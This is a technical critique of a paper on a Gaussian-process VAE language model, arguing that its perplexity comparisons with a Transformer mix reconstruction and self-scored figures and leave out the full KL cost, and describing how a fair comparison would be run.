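*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (Ruffenach, December 2025) examines whether hidden variables can encode the order of a text so that the decoder can produce every token at once. The model has a hidden vector of 48 numbers for each token. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which neighbouring points are correlated, so the hidden vectors form a continuous path through the text. An ablated version draws each vector independently.

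Ruffenach compared the model, which has 18.3 million parameters, with a small left-to-right Transformer of 30.5 million. Both used GPT-2's tokenizer and trained for 5,000 steps on 64-token blocks of WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Measure | Latent model | Ablated version | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 3.26 | not given | 655 |
| Continuation perplexity | 3.17 | 2.35 | 14.12 |
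| GPT-2's perplexity on the outputs | 162,608 | 284,634 | 109 |
| Output tokens to which GPT-2 gave a probability below 0.0001 | 86% | 94% | 11% |
| Repeated two-token sequences | 0% | 0% | 25% |

On the first two rows, the latent model looks far better than the Transformer. On the next two, its text looks close to random.

Ruffenach warns against comparing the validation figures. The 3.26 is a reconstruction perplexity, computed with hidden variables inferred from the validation text, while the 655 is an ordinary held-out perplexity. The Transformer was also deliberately limited, and Ruffenach describes it as a reference point rather than a serious competitor. Ruffenach instead compares the models on continuation perplexity, which he or she considers fairer, and concludes that the latent model has a higher "internal likelihood" than the Transformer.

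### Who wrote the continuations?

Whether continuation perplexity is any fairer depends on whether the models scored human or generated text, and the paper is unclear about which. It refers to "held-out" continuations, which normally means human text, but it also describes taking openings from the corpus, generating completions and having each model score them.

The Transformer's continuations were almost certainly generated by the model rather than taken from human text. Their perplexity of 14.12 is a loss of 2.65 nats per token, while the Transformer's loss on human validation text was 6.48. If the continuations were human text and made up the second half of each 64-token block, then by the chain rule the first half would need an average loss of 10.3 nats for the whole block to average 6.48, which is nearly as bad as uniform guessing. GPT-2 also scored the three models differently, but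 it would have given them the same score if their continuations had all been the same human text.

The 14.12 is therefore a self-scored continuation perplexity, which mostly measures how much probability the Transformer assigns to its own text. The published perplexities of small GPT-style models on WikiText-103, typically 15 to 40, are for human text, on which this Transformer scored 655. Ruffenach instead compares the 14.12 with that range and takes their closeness as a sign that the Transformer is behaving normally.

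A self-score is even less informative for the latent model. In a separate test on the smaller WikiText-2, the latent model continued "The meaning of life" for 64 tokens and gave its own continuation a perplexity of 1.57. GPT-2 gave the same tokens a perplexity of 43,700. The latent model's score was low because its decoder had hidden variables describing the continuation. The score shows that the model could reconstruct what it had written, but the copying model can do that too, even though it writes random tokens.

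The 3.17 may be a different kind of figure from the other two in its row. In further tests on WikiText-103, Ruffenach often gives two continuation perplexities for the latent model:

| Length setting (tokens) | Latent model, validation | Latent model, "continuation" | Latent model, self-score | Ablated version, self-score | Transformer, self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 1.65 | 2.08 | not given |
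| 2,048 | 3.68 | 3.81 | 1.59 | 2.14 | 18.49 |
| 3,072 | 3.83 | 3.96 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 39.19 |

The "continuation" figures are close to the validation figures (3.17 and 3.26, for example), while the self-scores are about half as high. The ablated version's 2.35 and the Transformer's 14.12 look more like self-scores. The main comparison may therefore compare the latent model's reconstruction of human text with the other two models' scores on their own output.

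This would also explain why the ablated version scored 2.35 in the main comparison, better than the full model's 3.17, although the paper's argument is that the correlations help. The ablated version did worse than the full model in all three tests in the table and at a length of 512 (2.09 against 1.61). At 1,024, the two were almost equal, at 3.37 and 3.33. Even a consistent advantage would be weak evidence about the Gaussian process, because the prior affects only the KL term, which a reconstruction perplexity leaves out.

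A companion paper, *Latent Autoregression via Gaussian-Process Priors in Variational Autoencoders* (Ruffenach, 2025), has a similar problem. It defines "PPL(cont)" as continuation perplexity in one place and "continuous perplexity" in another. The Transformer's validation and continuation perplexities on WikiText-2 are both 326.94. Two separate measurements are unlikely to agree to five digits, so the continuation figure is probably the validation figure entered again. The latent models' scores in the same column are between 1.33 and 1.82.

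### Adding the missing KL cost

Ruffenach reports both parts of the latent model's likelihood bound but never adds them up at full weight. The sum below is calculated from the published WikiText-103 figures and does not appear in the paper:

| | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 1.58 |
| KL cost | 12.0 |
| Total | 13.58 |
| Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary | 10.82 |
| Transformer, exact loss | 6.48 |

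A total of 13.58 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 790,000. The reconstruction perplexity of 3.26 corresponds to a loss of 1.18 nats, not 1.58, probably because training used a smoothed loss. Using 1.18 would lower the total to 13.18 nats, which is still well above the loss from uniform guessing.

On WikiText-2, where Ruffenach limited the KL term to 8 nats, the same sum is 0.95 + 8.0, or 8.95 nats. That is better than uniform guessing, but it means only that the perplexity is at most about 7,700. The Transformer's exact perplexity on that corpus was 24.0.

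These totals are upper limits on the latent model's loss, and the true loss could be much lower, so they don't prove that the model predicts text worse than the Transformer, or even worse than uniform guessing. There is reason to expect a large gap between the limit and the true loss, because the encoder's random variation is independent for each hidden vector, while under the prior neighbouring vectors vary together. The encoder therefore can't represent the correlations that the correct distribution of hidden variables probably has. But the published figures also give no evidence that the latent model predicts WikiText-103 better than uniform guessing.

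The KL term of 12.0 may also be too low, because Ruffenach capped this term during training and the reported value is exactly the cap. If the true value was higher, the total of 13.58 would be too low to count as a valid upper bound on the loss.

Ruffenach does report a bound of −9.92 nats per token, but it isn't the standard one. The published numbers fit a sum of the reconstruction loss, a second likelihood term of 6.70 nats and the KL cost multiplied by about 0.137:

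1.58 + 6.70 + 0.137 × 12.0 = 9.92

The companion paper gives a similar weight, about 0.126, for its own runs. Giving the KL term a low weight is a common and legitimate way to train a VAE, since it encourages the model to use its hidden variables. But a valid bound has to include the whole KL term, and the 9.92 includes only 1.6 of the 12 nats. The low weight also helps explain why the full total is so high. During training, the model could improve its reconstruction by storing more information in the hidden variables, and only about a seventh of the resulting increase in the KL term was added to the loss.

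The two ways of counting can lead to very different judgments of a model, as an experiment in the companion paper shows. When Ruffenach replaced the Gaussian process with a prior that had no correlations, the KL term fell from about 12 nats to about 3. Continuation perplexity rose from 1.61 by 0.15 to 0.30, an increase of less than 0.2 nats per token. If reconstruction of human text worsened by a similar amount, the full bound improved by almost 9 nats, although the paper treats the change as a loss of quality.

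### Is GPT-2 biased against the latent model?

Ruffenach suggests that GPT-2 gave extremely poor scores because it favours text from models that, like GPT-2, predict each token from the ones before it. A latent model organises its text through hidden variables instead, so GPT-2 could give that text a low probability even if it were coherent. On this view, GPT-2's perplexity measures how similar a text is to the output of left-to-right models, not how good it is.

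Generative perplexity is lower when text resembles the scoring model's training data or repeats itself. A quarter of the two-token sequences in the Transformer's WikiText-103 output were repeats. On WikiText-2, the Transformer fell into short loops within 32 tokens, and GPT-2 assigned these loops very low perplexities. The Transformer's score of 109 on WikiText-103 is therefore poor evidence that it writes well.

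GPT-2 computes perplexity from the finished tokens alone, without access to the process that produced them. It gives human-written text perplexities of roughly 10 to 30, even though people don't write by sampling from a Transformer. Parallel generation is not an obstacle in itself either. In Franca and Tong's benchmark, the trained diffusion models and their relatives all had perplexities below 111 under the same family of scorer.

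The latent model's score is also too high for a mild preference to explain. If tokens are picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, the expected log loss is at least ln V, because any scorer's probabilities average 1/V over the vocabulary. For GPT-2, that minimum is 10.82 nats, or a perplexity of 50,257. The latent model's output had a perplexity of 162,608, well within the range expected of random tokens. A few strange words in otherwise good text couldn't easily have caused this, because GPT-2 gave 86% of the tokens a probability below 0.0001.

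Ruffenach describes the continuations as linguistically valid, but the paper prints none of them and reports no human ratings, so readers cannot check whether GPT-2 missed something. Each model's GPT-2 score in the main comparison may also come from a single 64-token continuation. The shares of improbable tokens for the three models (0.859, 0.938 and 0.109) match 55, 60 and 7 tokens out of 64 to three decimal places, and the Transformer's repetition rate of 0.254 matches 16 of the 63 adjacent pairs in a text of that length.

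The paper's other evidence for coherence concerns loops and hidden variables. On WikiText-2, the full model never fell into a permanent loop in texts of up to 3,072 tokens, while every text from the ablated version did at that length. Random tokens don't loop either, so the absence of loops doesn't by itself show coherence. GPT-2's perplexity on the full model's text rose from 3,790 at 32 tokens to 25,500 at 512, which doesn't suggest that the text stayed coherent as it got longer. Over the same range, GPT-2's perplexity on the ablated version's text fell from 209,000 to 30,400 as that text became more repetitive.

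The full model's hidden vectors were more orderly. Successive vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.57, compared with about zero in the ablated version, and their paths had a far higher probability density under the Gaussian process. We should expect this, because the full model draws its paths from the Gaussian process, while the ablated version draws each point independently. Ruffenach calls the orderly paths coherent, but a smooth path of hidden vectors can still produce unrelated sentences.

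### What a fair comparison needs

To compare how well the two kinds of model predict, an evaluator should give both the same human text, split into the same tokens. The left-to-right model's loss is exact. For the latent-variable model, the reconstruction loss plus the full KL term, without a cap or reduced weight, gives an upper bound on the loss. Sampling many values of the hidden variables for each text and averaging p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x) before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound. If even this bound is higher than the left-to-right model's loss, the evaluator can't tell which model predicts better.

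Subtracting an upper bound on the opening's loss from an upper bound on the whole passage's loss does not give a bound on the continuation's loss. Suppose the upper bounds are 300 nats for the passage and 150 for the opening, while the true losses are 280 and 110. Subtraction gives 150 nats for the continuation, but its true loss is 170.

A sounder method is to infer hidden variables from the opening alone, let the prior extend them and have the decoder score the human continuation:

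P(c | o) = average of p(c|z), with z drawn using only the opening o

The evaluator has to average the probabilities over many draws before taking the logarithm. Since the draws don't depend on the continuation, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, and the result is a real continuation perplexity for this way of generating text. A Gaussian process suits the method because it has an exact formula for extending a path from its first part. The companion paper suggests generating continuations this way as future work. In practice, the evaluator might need an enormous number of draws, because very few would make the human continuation probable.

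The choice of baseline Transformer could also easily decide the result of a comparison, because Ruffenach's Transformers had perplexities of 24.0 in one paper and 326.94 in the other on versions of the same corpus. Both models should have had a similar amount of tuning and several training runs each. In the companion paper, Ruffenach acknowledges using only one run per model.

None of this would show which model writes more coherently. Readers would have to compare complete texts of the same length, written from the same openings, without knowing which model wrote each one. The evaluator should also publish a random sample of the texts. In Ruffenach's comparison, readers would probably have learned more from a page of each model's output than from the perplexities of 3.17 and 14.12.
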